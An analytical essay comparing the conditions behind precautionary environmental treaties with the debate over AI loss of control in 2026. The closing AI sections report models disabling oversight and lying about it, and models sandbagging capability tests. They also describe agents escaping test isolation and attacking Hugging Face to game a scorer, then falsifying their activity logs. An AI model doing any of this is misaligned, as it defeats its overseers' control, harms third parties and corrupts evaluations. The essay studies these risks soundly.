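In the ozone talks, information about costs seems to have taken the place of scientific consensus. In 1985 governments could estimate neither the costs nor the benefits of cutting CFCs, and they agreed on research. They signed limits only after DuPont had given a rough date and price for substitutes. DeSombre stresses that the costs were still uncertain in 1987, so governments couldn't be sure they would be low. They did have reason to think they could bear them, and that weaker condition is probably the one that matters.

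### Outvoting the doubters

When no government has a veto, a majority can act while some governments remain unpersuaded. The 1983 suspension of radioactive dumping, for example, would not have passed if it had required consensus among governments.

In the ozone regime, majority voting mattered after the treaty was in force. Under the adjustment procedure, a two-thirds majority can make changes that bind even the parties that vote against them. Since the London amendments, that majority has had to include a majority of developing countries and a majority of industrialised ones. The parties made most of the dramatic cuts this way, without waiting for parliaments to ratify them. DeSombre finds it astonishing how little scholars have written about the procedure.

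States can reach agreement without the power to outvote objectors, as they did on the Cartagena Protocol, whose negotiators worked by consensus. That power may also not be enough, since governments in the UN General Assembly could have outvoted Iceland on bottom trawling and chose not to.

A vote shows what most governments want, but outvoted states can often opt out or carry on regardless, so an agreement needs some other way to bring them in.

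### Barrett on trade measures

The economist Scott Barrett thinks trade restrictions can sometimes do this. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), he argues that an effective treaty must get countries to join, comply, and make a real change in their behaviour. Negotiators can easily achieve the first two by giving up the third, because countries will join a treaty that requires nothing of them.

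His explanation of why the threat in the Montreal Protocol worked starts with *leakage*. If only some countries had limited CFCs, factories elsewhere would have supplied their customers, and the chemicals would still have reached the atmosphere. Members could have prevented this by refusing to trade with outsiders, so they had their own reason to carry out the threat, and outsiders had reason to believe it.

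Each new member of the Montreal Protocol also reduced the market left for countries outside it. *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, an Inside Climate News article that draws on Barrett's work, describes a tipping point after which countries had almost no choice but to join. Barrett says the parties never had to impose the trade restrictions. They also didn't need the planned ban on goods made *with* CFCs, which they dropped after experts found it impracticable.

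Some statistical evidence supports linking trade to environmental treaties. Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman (2022), in *Strengthening International Environmental Agreements through Trade Policy*, report that countries ratified amendments to the Montreal Protocol faster when they liberalised trade. A government that is opening its markets may also be more willing to sign treaties in general, so the association alone doesn't show that trade policy caused the faster ratification.

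The main evidence against the trade threat's influence is that China and India waited for the fund before joining the Protocol. DeSombre notes that Mexico was the only developing country producing these chemicals that signed at the start. The threat did provide leverage, but not enough to persuade countries that might barely have felt the sanctions.

Barrett himself doubts that the method would work everywhere. A more severe threat is usually less credible, because carrying it out also hurts the country that made it. The target may regard the demand as illegitimate and retaliate. He also calls the starting conditions of the ozone treaty "unusually favourable", partly because the companies that made CFCs were best placed to sell the replacements.

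His argument depends on there being a product that other countries can refuse to buy. The United States could threaten to stop buying Japanese fish, but Britain wasn't exporting its radioactive waste, so the pressure there came from the seamen. The London Protocol had no comparable leverage behind it, probably because it needed none, since the parties had already accepted most of the costs in earlier decisions.

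### Early movers and campaigns

When a government restricts something at home, its companies worry about foreign competitors who face no such rule. They may ask for a treaty, whatever they think of the science. American CFC producers did this in 1986. The European Union had a similar motive in the Cartagena talks, where a precautionary treaty would help it defend its existing rules.

Early action can also hinder a treaty, as it did in the ozone talks of 1985, when each side had become committed to a measure that would cost it little. Early action may also be partly a sign that a treaty was already easier to reach, because governments tend to act first where acting costs little.

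Campaigners can use a dramatic event to make an activity harder to continue, though they rarely settle the scientific question. The Brent Spar is the strongest example, because Shell gave in to them even though the evidence of harm was weak.

The campaign against bottom trawling failed even though many marine scientists supported it. The London Protocol passed without any event of its own that the public would remember. Some evidence also suggests that public pressure gets too much credit. In interviews about climate policy that Sprinz and Vaahtoranta review, political leaders seemed to have pushed for action because of their own beliefs about the problem. Those interviews covered only five rich countries and one issue, so they are weak evidence about driftnet fishing or waste dumping.

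### Catching cheats and changing the terms

A government that already doubts the danger will be even less willing to accept restrictions if it suspects others will cheat. A complete ban on large driftnets was attractive partly because it was easier to enforce than closed areas.

But states have often agreed without much prospect of catching violators. The Soviet Union had been dumping radioactive waste in secret for decades when the other parties suspended the practice. The ozone regime had a large black market within a few years. According to DeSombre, industry estimates suggested that up to 20% of the CFCs then in use had been bought illegally, and inspectors had trouble telling new CFCs from recycled ones, which were legal. The ability to detect violations affects whether an agreement works, but these cases give little reason to think that states need it before they will sign.

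Revisable terms limit the harm from a rule that turns out to be unnecessary. If the parties can relax the rule when the evidence changes, a sceptical government can accept it as a trial. The Montreal Protocol is the usual example, although its parties used its reviews mostly to tighten the limits.

Supporters of a trawling moratorium proposed it as an interim measure, but states rejected it. Opponents may have doubted that it would be temporary. The suspension of radioactive waste dumping had begun as a temporary measure and later became a ban.

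### Agreeing on who must prove what

Governments that disagree about the facts can still agree on what should happen if the facts stay unclear. Suppose one government thinks there is an 80% chance that an activity is harmful and another puts the chance at 20%. They won't agree to ban it today, but they might agree to ban it in four years unless a joint review finds it safe.

If both governments trust the review to get the right answer, the worried one puts the chance of a ban at 80% and the sceptical one puts it at 20%. Each thinks the deal favours its side, so they can sign because they disagree, much as two people can make a bet.

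This works less well if the review may be inconclusive. If both governments see a 50% chance of that, and the ban takes effect when it happens, the sceptical government now expects a ban with 60% probability (the inconclusive half, plus a fifth of the other half) and the worried government with 90%. A sceptical government that does this calculation will fight over the default almost as hard as over the ban itself.

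The driftnet resolution of 1989 roughly made restriction the default unless the evidence showed it was unnecessary. Japan could hope that its observer data would clear the squid fleet, but the doubts that remained in the end counted against the fleet. The last step of the original CFC cuts would also take effect unless a large majority stopped it.

The Cartagena Protocol is a better example of agreement on a rule. Exporters and importers agreed that a country may refuse to import modified seed when the evidence is incomplete. They had not settled how dangerous modified crops were, and many of them still disagree about it.

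In other cases, some governments imposed the rule on others. The parties to the London Convention voted in 1985 to ask for proof that dumping was harmless, over the objections of several governments. Trade pressure led Japan to accept the wording about proof for driftnets.

Countries probably find it easiest to agree on a rule about proof before they know whom it will hurt. The London Convention's parties accepted precaution in general terms in 1991, before settling its consequences for radioactive waste. Members of the seabed authority already knew which companies a test of "sufficient" evidence would stop when they failed to agree on one in 2026.

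### How much the science still did

Some researchers hold that an environmental regime cannot form without scientific consensus, bearable costs, and some fairness between rich and poor countries. On this view, the eight conditions only helped governments finish reaching agreement after the experts had agreed on the essentials.

Experts in all six cases had already agreed on something, usually the mechanism. They accepted that chlorine destroys ozone, that driftnets drown dolphins and that pollen carries modified genes. No government in these negotiations tried to restrict something that scientists thought could not do harm. When governments signed the Montreal Protocol, scientists had already measured the ozone hole, though its cause was unsettled. DeSombre writes that nobody had then seen CFCs destroy the ozone layer and calls the protocol the first global treaty on a problem that was still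 theoretical, which goes a bit far.

Agreement on a mechanism may therefore be necessary, but these cases can't test that because all of them had it. Such agreement also can't explain why some proposals succeeded and others didn't, since scientists also understood how trawling causes damage.

Most of the specialists who assessed radioactive dumping expected very little harm, as did most of those who assessed the Brent Spar, but states restricted both activities. These cases are the best evidence against the claim that science was the main reason states acted, because the conditions in the table outweighed the expert advice governments had, rather than just filling a gap in the evidence.

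The ozone case is evidence for the opposite view. DuPont, and then the parties to the treaty, accepted a complete phase-out only after scientists had attributed the ozone hole to CFCs. Without these later findings, the treaty might well have continued to require only a 50% cut.

### What nine cases can support

Even if each is rated only as present or absent, eight conditions can combine in 256 ways, and there are only nine cases. No statistical method can separate the effects of the conditions with so few cases.

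A cheap substitute lowers the cost of a national ban, a national ban gives companies a reason to want a treaty, and companies that want a treaty will look harder for substitutes. Because these factors reinforce one another, it makes little sense to ask which one caused the Montreal Protocol.

The cases aren't independent either. Four of the six agreements concern marine pollution or fishing, and two of those came from the same governments under the same convention. If marine agreements are unusual, perhaps because few voters earn a living from dumping waste at sea, most of the evidence may not apply to other kinds of agreement.

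Classifying these cases as successes or failures is partly a matter of judgment. The Cartagena Protocol counts as a success here although it bans nothing, while the 2006 trawling resolution and the 2018 gene-drive decision count as failures although they were also compromises on softer terms. The Protocol is a binding treaty, which is a reasonable ground for the distinction. But if it were classed as a failure, earlier action and market leverage would both look less important.

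Given those limits, no single condition in the table looks necessary, since each was missing or only partly met in at least one agreement. More broadly, in all six agreements, the states that could have made the agreement fail ended up with a way to comply that put a bearable burden on them. Some had an alternative, some received money or would have been worse off refusing, and the grain exporters got softer terms.

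This explanation comes close to saying that states agreed because they preferred to agree, but it is a little more useful because an observer can look for substitutes, threats and funds before a vote. In 2006, an observer would have found no threat or payment aimed at Iceland and could have predicted that a moratorium would fail.

States clearly don't need scientific consensus about the size of the harm, as the radioactive waste and Brent Spar cases show. They probably do need the burden to be bearable for the governments able to block or ignore the deal. Market leverage and majority voting seem to help mainly when a few governments hold out. Earlier action probably helps too, though it may partly reflect a light burden. Campaigns and revisable terms can make agreement easier, and the evidence that detection helps is weaker. Nine cases are too few to rank these factors. A treaty that imposed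 a heavy burden on an unwilling major power, with no substitute, payment, threat or exemption, would disprove the claim that the burden must be bearable.

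## Judging precautionary agreements by later evidence

Money, pressure and voting rules help explain why states signed these agreements, but they don't establish whether the states were right to sign. Later evidence can show whether the feared harm was real, but it can't by itself show whether a government decided well, because careful and careless decisions can both turn out well or badly.

### The swine flu vaccinations of 1976

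A public health case illustrates this better than any of the treaties. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of flu, and one died. The strain resembled the one that killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner's chapter in a 2013 European Environment Agency report, describes the evidence American officials had. No new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. The last epidemic, in 1968, had killed 33,000 Americans and cost the country $3.9 billion, while vaccinating everyone would cost about $135 million. If the vaccine worked perfectly, a 3.5% chance of another epidemic like the one in 1968 would have justified the programme on financial grounds alone.

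President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population against an epidemic that never came. Officials suspended the programme in December because of a possible link to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By then, about 40 million people had received the vaccine.

Hansen and Tickner count the programme as a false positive, but they don't think it was obviously the wrong decision, given what scientists knew. A better criticism is that officials didn't follow one adviser's suggestion to make the vaccine and store it until the danger was clearer. Officials feared they couldn't distribute it in time, since in 1957 they had used only about a quarter of the doses before the main outbreaks. Still, stockpiling would have left them free to vaccinate later, and vaccination can't be reversed.

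The same reasoning applies to successes. The Montreal Protocol turned out well, but its negotiators would have had the same evidence in 1987 even if CFCs had later proved harmless.

### Ten years of waiting, in numbers

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a profitable activity is harmful. If it is, it does $10 billion of damage a decade. Restricting it costs $2 billion a decade. A study will reliably establish whether it is harmful in ten years, and the government is planning for the next 40. The table uses these invented figures to show the government's expected losses under each policy, in billions of dollars.

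| Policy | Damage stops with the activity | Damage persists |
|---|---|---|
| Allow for all 40 years | 4.0 | 16.0 |
| Allow for ten years, then follow the study | 1.6 | 4.6 |
| Restrict for ten years, then follow the study | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Restrict for all 40 years | 8.0 | 8.0 |

In the first column, allowing the activity during the study carries a 10% chance of $10 billion in damage, or $1 billion on average. The government also has a 10% chance of having to restrict the activity for the other three decades, which would cost $6 billion and so adds $0.6 billion on average. Restricting first costs $2 billion for certain, plus the same $0.6 billion. The government should therefore allow the activity while it waits for the evidence. Waiting for the evidence is worth $2.4 billion, the difference between the first two rows.

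In the second column, the damage continues long after the activity stops, as it does with CFCs, so one decade of activity eventually costs $40 billion. Allowing the activity during the study costs $4 billion on average, so the government should restrict it first. The study is worth even more in this case. Restricting the activity for all 40 years costs $8 billion, but restricting it until the study is finished costs an average of only $2.6 billion, because there is a 90% chance that the government can then lift the restriction.

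This also means that nine out of ten such restrictions would turn out to be unnecessary. Anyone who judged the policy by counting false positives would call it a failure, even though it was the best choice available.

When the damage persists, a government should restrict first if it puts the chance of harm above 5%, since 5% of $40 billion is the $2 billion that a decade of restraint costs. Scientists can rarely tell a 4% chance from a 6% chance, so two governments can read the same evidence honestly and reach opposite conclusions.

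The example treats the activity as either harmful or harmless. In a discussion of how regulators classify carcinogens, the US National Academies call this useful for showing why the consequences of the two errors matter, but note that real problems are rarely so clear-cut.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Critics of precaution often predict that it will produce many false positives. When the European Environment Agency prepared its first report on missed warnings, published in 2001, the editors asked industry for examples of needless precaution and received no suitable ones. Hansen and Tickner therefore searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They collected 88 alleged false positives, most of them from a handful of publications.

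To confirm a case, they required that a regulator had taken action against a suspected risk, and that later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the risk did not exist. Their full list sorts the cases as follows:

| Category | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| The evidence is still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| No regulator acted on the alarm | 11 |
| The critics considered only part of the risk | 7 |
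| Reducing one risk would have raised another | 6 |
| Confirmed false positive | 4 |

The four confirmed false positives involved swine flu, a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, American reluctance to approve food irradiation, and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned. Only two restricted a product. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are rare and that fear of them is no reason to avoid warranted precautions.

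The figures support a weaker conclusion than that. The chapter draws on an earlier article, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). Cox (2007) replied to it in the same journal with *Regulatory False Positives*. He thought the exercise was an excellent idea but objected that the researchers had labelled many highly uncertain risks "real". According to Cox, they did so, for example, because a substance had no known safe threshold or because they treated a regulator's deliberately cautious estimate as the true value. By the first criterion, radioactive waste at sea would count as a real risk however small the dose. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

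The selection of cases also favours precaution. Critics had alleged that all 88 were false positives, but they included some very poor examples, such as ozone depletion and PCBs. A low rate of confirmation may mainly show that the critics chose badly. To learn how often regulators act on false positives, researchers would have to check the outcomes of a representative sample of regulations. The test for a false positive is also demanding, so all 32 undecided cases count in precaution's favour by default.

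### How a ban hides its own errors

Hansen and Tickner suggest that false positives may do less lasting harm than false negatives because regulators can catch over-regulation quickly. Their examples don't fit this well. They report that US regulators approved no new uses of food irradiation for twenty years after the late 1960s, but they also describe an approval in 1983, which would make the gap closer to fifteen years. Congress required a warning on products containing saccharin in 1977 and didn't repeal the requirement until 2000.

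These errors became clear because evidence continued to accumulate. Saccharin stayed on sale, the flu season passed without an epidemic, and laboratories could irradiate food whether or not shops sold it. By 1982 American regulators had more than 400 toxicological studies of irradiated food to review, though they thought only five were good enough to support its safety on their own.

A complete ban on an activity in the open sea prevents most of this evidence from being gathered, as the driftnet moratorium did. The people who lose out may not know it, since nobody can identify the patients whom an unapproved product would have helped.

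False negatives can also stay hidden for decades, as the harm from asbestos did. But they usually leave patients or damaged ecosystems that researchers can eventually count, so a historical comparison of the two errors is biased toward finding false negatives.

### Sunstein on the risks of precaution

*Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) makes a more basic objection, rejecting the strong version of the principle "because it leads in no direction at all". Sunstein argues that every option, including regulating and doing nothing, carries some risk, so a rule against taking unproven risks forbids them all.

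In the worked example, restraint cost money but did no other harm. If the substitute for the restricted activity does an average of $3 billion of damage a decade, restraint costs $5 billion a decade, and the break-even chance of harm rises from 5% to 12.5%. At a 10% chance of harm, the government should now let the activity continue while it waits for the study, even though the damage persists.

In *Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein accepts that it can make sense to spend heavily to prevent an unlikely but complete disaster, but he argues that nobody can insure against everything at once.

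Sunstein's argument defeats precaution as a general philosophy, but it is weaker against the six agreements, because each targets particular activities and so gives guidance. They should be judged by whether their negotiators considered the risks of restricting those activities, and their record is mixed. The ozone regime took until 2016 to agree on controlling the greenhouse gases that partly replaced CFCs, and the London Protocol rules out comparing sea dumping with land disposal for any waste not on its list. Opponents of the gene-drive moratorium made Sunstein's argument about a specific risk, malaria.

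### Six verdicts on the science

The verdicts below concern only the scientific premise of each agreement, and several are open to argument.

- *Montreal Protocol*: vindicated, because CFCs proved more destructive than the models of 1987 predicted.
- *Radioactive waste ban*: doubtful for the drums in the Atlantic, since the calculated doses to people were tiny, though researchers are still studying seabed life.
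- *Driftnet moratorium*: unresolved, because the nets killed great numbers of animals but nobody established what this did to most populations.
- *London Protocol*: unresolved, because it prohibits wastes that nobody has studied and no single finding could confirm or refute it.
- *OSPAR ban*: doubtful for structures like the Brent Spar, and less so for platforms with contaminated storage cells.
- *Cartagena Protocol*: unresolved, because the main crops have a good record so far that says little about newer organisms.

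Hansen and Tickner also list ozone depletion as a real risk and genetically modified organisms as undecided. Ozone, the case defenders of precaution cite most, is the only one of the six in which later evidence clearly justified precaution.

An agreement based on a doubtful premise is not necessarily a mistake. A finding of no harm refutes a prediction of harm, but some people had other reasons to support a ban on dumping radioactive waste at sea. They preferred to keep the waste where someone could inspect and retrieve it, or they thought the ocean was the wrong place for waste of any kind. OSPAR was therefore not necessarily inconsistent when it confirmed its own total ban after the 1995 surveillance report found no evidence of harm.

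Reasons like these are convenient because no measurement can disprove them and a government can adopt one after its scientific argument has failed. It helps to check whether anyone gave the reason beforehand. For radioactive waste, campaigners had objected in principle since the 1970s, and the convention's own panel raised the problem of retrieval before the vote. Such a reason still has to be weighed against drawbacks, including the risk to workers who handle the waste on land.

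### Who can reopen the question

A restriction based on uncertain evidence is easier to defend if someone must review that evidence later. The agreements differ greatly in the review they require.

| Agreement | When the rule comes up for review | What it takes to loosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | At least every four years, after expert panels report | Consensus, or two-thirds of the parties, including majorities of developing and of industrialised countries |
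| Radioactive waste ban | Every 25 years, after a scientific study | Two-thirds of the votes |
| OSPAR ban | Regularly since 2003, with the aim of reducing the exceptions | A new decision, by unanimity or, failing that, three-quarters |
| London Protocol list | When a party proposes a change | Two-thirds of the votes |
| Driftnet moratorium | No fixed date | A new General Assembly resolution |
| Cartagena Protocol | Whenever new evidence leads an importing country to reconsider | A decision by that country alone |

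The ozone reviews are frequent and technical, and the parties have repeatedly acted on them. OSPAR's reviews are frequent enough but cover only whether to make the ban stricter.

The parties treated the 25-year study largely as a formality, and the *Report of the fortieth consultative meeting* (2019) shows how little urgency they felt in November 2018, three months before the deadline. The secretariat had asked the IAEA about jointly publishing the literature review for the study but had made no further progress, and after a "brief discussion" the parties invited it to keep trying. The parties also lacked basic information on other waste. Only 32% of them had reported what they had allowed to be dumped in 2016, and a questionnaire about sewage sludge had received one reply.

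The parties do not appear to have loosened any of the six agreements because new evidence showed that an activity was harmless. The parties to the London Protocol allowed carbon dioxide storage in 2006 because the prohibition blocked a way to limit climate change. The EU's new law on gene-edited plants is the clearest relaxation on scientific grounds, and the EU could pass it without asking the other parties to the Cartagena Protocol.

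The survival of a ban is poor evidence that it was right. One reason is that voting rules can make a ban hard to lift. If all 87 parties to the London Convention voted on lifting the radioactive waste ban, 30 of them could keep it in place. But nobody has tested this, because no party has shown interest in dumping again. States that once dumped waste have paid for other ways to store it, and companies that invested in a substitute often want the ban to stay.

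Government inertia can change which option costs less in the worked example. Suppose the damage persists, and the government lifts the restriction only half the time when the study finds the activity harmless. Restricting first then costs $5.3 billion on average instead of $2.6 billion, which is more than the $4.6 billion for allowing the activity first. But governments can be just as slow to stop a profitable activity. If the government also acts on a finding of harm only half the time, allowing the activity first costs $10.3 billion.

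## What AI experts dispute and what the evidence of 2026 shows

A government can often wait for better evidence if the harm from an activity stops when the activity does. Loss of control over AI would be different. Researchers use the term for situations in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Nobody has observed such a situation, and experts disagree about whether one will ever occur.

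Experts who worry about AI focus mainly on *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Companies increasingly run these models as *agents*, programs that pursue a task through many steps with little supervision. Agents could do severe harm if people lose control of them or if they follow a malicious person's instructions. The evidence for malicious use is better, since criminals already use AI in cyberattacks, for example. Loss of control is the harder case for governments because so much of the evidence is indirect.

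### Three assessments with overlapping authors

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) came out in February and covers evidence published before December 2025. Governments commissioned the series after a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, and more than 100 experts contributed to this edition.

The same month, the UN General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint a 40-member scientific panel on AI, with the United States and Paraguay against and China and Russia in favour (Euronews, *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm*, 2026). The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report in July. The report represents a "broad consensus" but does not commit any member to every point. The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

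In September, 22 researchers assessed whether AI could radically speed up its own development (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*). They included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark.

These three documents are less independent than they look. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the first, co-chairs the UN panel and co-wrote the third, and Hinton advised on the first. But two sceptics also worked on the February report, Arvind Narayanan as a senior adviser and Sayash Kapoor as a member of the writing group. They are known for arguing that AI is a "normal technology" that will spread slowly and remain under human control.

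### How people could lose control

Bengio and colleagues identify three conditions for loss of control. An AI system would need the capability to undermine human control and a tendency to use that capability, and people would have to deploy it where it had enough access to do damage.

An AI system can meet the second condition without malice. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. It had learned a goal that matched the intended one only during training. Researchers call a system *misaligned* when its behaviour conflicts with what its developers or users intend.

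Laboratory tests have produced more worrying examples. One model, told to achieve a goal "at all costs", disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what it had done. Other models scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions.

Most researchers accept that such behaviour occurs. They disagree about whether AI that behaves this way will ever be capable enough to defeat serious efforts to stop it. Some sceptics think AI will never become that capable, while others expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, has long argued that language models cannot reach human-level intelligence. He did not take part in the September paper, according to HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște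 o „explozie” periculoasă*, though his absence alone does not show what he thought of it.

In February, Bengio and colleagues concluded that existing systems could not cause a loss of control, because agents failed at long tasks and lost track of their progress. The UN panel was more worried about the means of control, finding that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking and that there is no scientific guarantee that agents will follow instructions.

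### Whether AI research could speed itself up

Much of the disagreement about future capability concerns a possible feedback loop, in which AI systems do more of the research that produces better AI systems and each generation arrives sooner than the last. By Anthropic's own count, its systems completed 26% of its AI research with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March.

The loop also has to overcome diminishing returns, because researchers usually find the easy improvements first. Chan and colleagues discuss a quantity called *r*, the returns to research effort, which compares these two forces. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computer chips, so that software twice as efficient provides twice as many researchers. In the simplest model, where twice as many researchers work twice as fast, *r* determines how long each further doubling takes:

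| Value of *r* | Time for each doubling, compared with the one before |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer |
| 1 | The same |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter |
| 1.9 | 28% shorter |

Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. They calculate that if *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed the loop, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

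That condition is very uncertain, as they acknowledge. The limited data suggest that the explosion could not happen if experiments need proportionally more computing power as models grow, and nobody knows whether they do. Some tasks may be hard to automate, and training a model can take three months or more. Productivity gains so far have not reached the threshold for an explosion, though Chan and colleagues think newer systems are probably approaching it.

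In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that the most extreme kind of growth, in which capability heads towards infinity at a fixed date, is harder to achieve than recent models imply. He stresses the time that each round of AI improvement takes. If each round always took three months, for example, there could be only four a year, however good each new generation was. His argument is only limited comfort, because he does not rule out very fast growth.

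A more basic objection is that AI's use in research is an ordinary extension of existing software tools. Some observers hold this view, which came up at a July 2025 expert workshop held by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Anthropic's 2026 figures make it harder to defend, although writing code and supervising experiments might still be the easier part of research.

### How likely and how severe

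Experts mostly agree that a permanent loss of control over AI would be very bad and could lead to human extinction. They disagree enormously about how likely such a loss is.

The research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers in 2023. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 5 or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. The survey also asked how likely it was that a feedback loop would make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, reports that 53% of respondents thought this at least 50% likely. This slightly overstates the result, because the 53% includes people who chose "about even" (41 to 60%), and only 29% chose a higher band.

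These answers are old for such a fast-moving field. They were also judgments, since the respondents had no tested model for estimating the probability of extinction from facts about AI systems. Researchers who build AI systems may not have any special skill at forecasting what society will do with them.

Some experts have since become more worried. Paul Christiano, an influential safety researcher, had long expected that AI would develop fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. In September 2026 he warned of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). One person's change of mind does not show how the field as a whole has moved. Academic researchers tend to be more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading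 companies, who see more of the evidence but also have reasons to believe in their product.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In early July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work in isolation. Some of their tasks were impossible because of flaws in the test.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 AI agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days to investigate.

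The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* relayed OpenAI's first report that the agents had broken in to steal the test's solutions. After examining the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, so they could get it to pass them on impossible tasks. The agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment. Agents also tried to falsify the records of their own activity, and about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained small falsifications.

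"Motive" here is an inference from the agents' behaviour and written reasoning, and it does not require that they had feelings or wanted anything in the human sense. Another limit is that people could not read so much material in the time available, so METR relied heavily on AI tools that it says were often unreliable. METR's data also missed a small part of the activity, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

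OpenAI published its own findings the same day, 26 August. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) describes them as an account of models hacking their way out of a test and notes that the company still had not disclosed everything.

### What the incident is evidence of

The incident bears most directly on the mechanism. The February assessment found only rudimentary forms of the relevant behaviour in specific laboratory settings, and reported that systems usually failed in basic ways or were caught. Five months later, hundreds of agents evaded their isolation, cooperated for days and attacked a real company. All three conditions in the February report were present to some degree.

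But the agents were pursuing a test score, and METR found no evidence that they were trying to escape human control permanently. The attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July. METR does not know why so many ended then, so the attack's end is poor evidence about whether people could have stopped a more determined group.

The incident settles very little about the size of the risk. A sceptic can reasonably call it a security failure that better isolation and properly checked tasks would have prevented. One of the investigators, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last. Both readings fit the facts, because the disagreement is about what more capable systems would do in a similar position.

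Investigators established fairly quickly that OpenAI's agents carried out the attack, and transcripts of the agents' actions make this finding much better supported than most claims about AI risk. Investigators have not established why the models behaved this way. Training may have taught them to pursue a passing score by any available means, or the unusual test may have brought out behaviour that would rarely appear elsewhere. METR has called for independent investigations of such causes, and The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies.

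### Disagreement about the remedy

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) separates the letter into three claims: that full automation is close, that it would be dangerous, and that the option to pace it is a good response. The distinction is useful because someone could accept the danger but doubt that governments can verify a slowdown.

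Chan and colleagues want governments to find out how far companies have automated their research, develop ways to constrain an intelligence explosion, and prepare society for its effects. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, GovAI's summary of their paper, lists options ranging from reporting requirements to a speed limit on the growth of capabilities. Reporting is easier to defend under uncertainty than a speed limit, because it is a small burden if the danger proves imaginary and supplies evidence if it is real. Narayanan and Kapoor favour making society more resilient, and have warned that restricting who can develop AI would concentrate power and could make matters worse.

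The February report and the UN panel's report do not recommend particular policies, and technical remedies are also unsettled. Bengio and colleagues describe alignment as an open scientific problem and report that penalising models for evading oversight can teach them to evade it less visibly. A company that tries to fix the problem this way could therefore see fewer warning signs without having reduced the risk.

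### The comparison with ozone in 1987

AI in 2026 resembles ozone in 1987 in that researchers have demonstrated parts of a mechanism but dispute the size of the danger, and a striking event has made the danger harder to ignore. The two cases look less alike when compared on each of the four questions separately.

| Question | Ozone when governments signed | Loss of control over AI in autumn 2026 |
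|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Nearly all experts accepted that chlorine from CFCs destroys ozone | Experts accept that agents sometimes evade oversight, but not that this could lead to a lasting loss of control |
| Magnitude | Models disagreed, but all predicted large losses if emissions kept growing | Estimates range from negligible to human extinction, with no agreed model |
| Attribution | A large measured loss without an established cause | An incident with a known perpetrator, but no severe harm to explain |
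| Remedy | Lower emissions would mean less chlorine | No proven way to keep highly autonomous systems under control |

The ozone hole was an example of the harm that scientists feared, and it was already enormous. Anyone who accepted the Antarctic measurements had to accept that a great deal of ozone had gone. The Hugging Face intrusion was at most a small precursor to an AI catastrophe, so someone can accept every finding about it and still think that such a catastrophe is very unlikely.

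Ozone researchers could settle the cause of the ozone hole by measurement, but AI researchers have no comparable test for how a more capable system will behave. AI models now regularly detect when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it used to be. AI companies also hold much of the evidence, and METR could examine the July transcripts only because OpenAI gave it access.

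The Ozone Trends Panel explained the ozone hole within three years of its discovery, and the chemicals it was studying did not change in that time. AI systems change while researchers are still writing their assessments. The UN panel calls this an *evidence dilemma* because the evidence governments need may arrive too late to use. The February report covers evidence only up to seven months before the Hugging Face attack. Chan and colleagues cite some tentative extrapolations in which AI completes months-long research projects by mid-2028, about a year after the UN panel's first full report is due.

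## Whether the same conditions hold for AI

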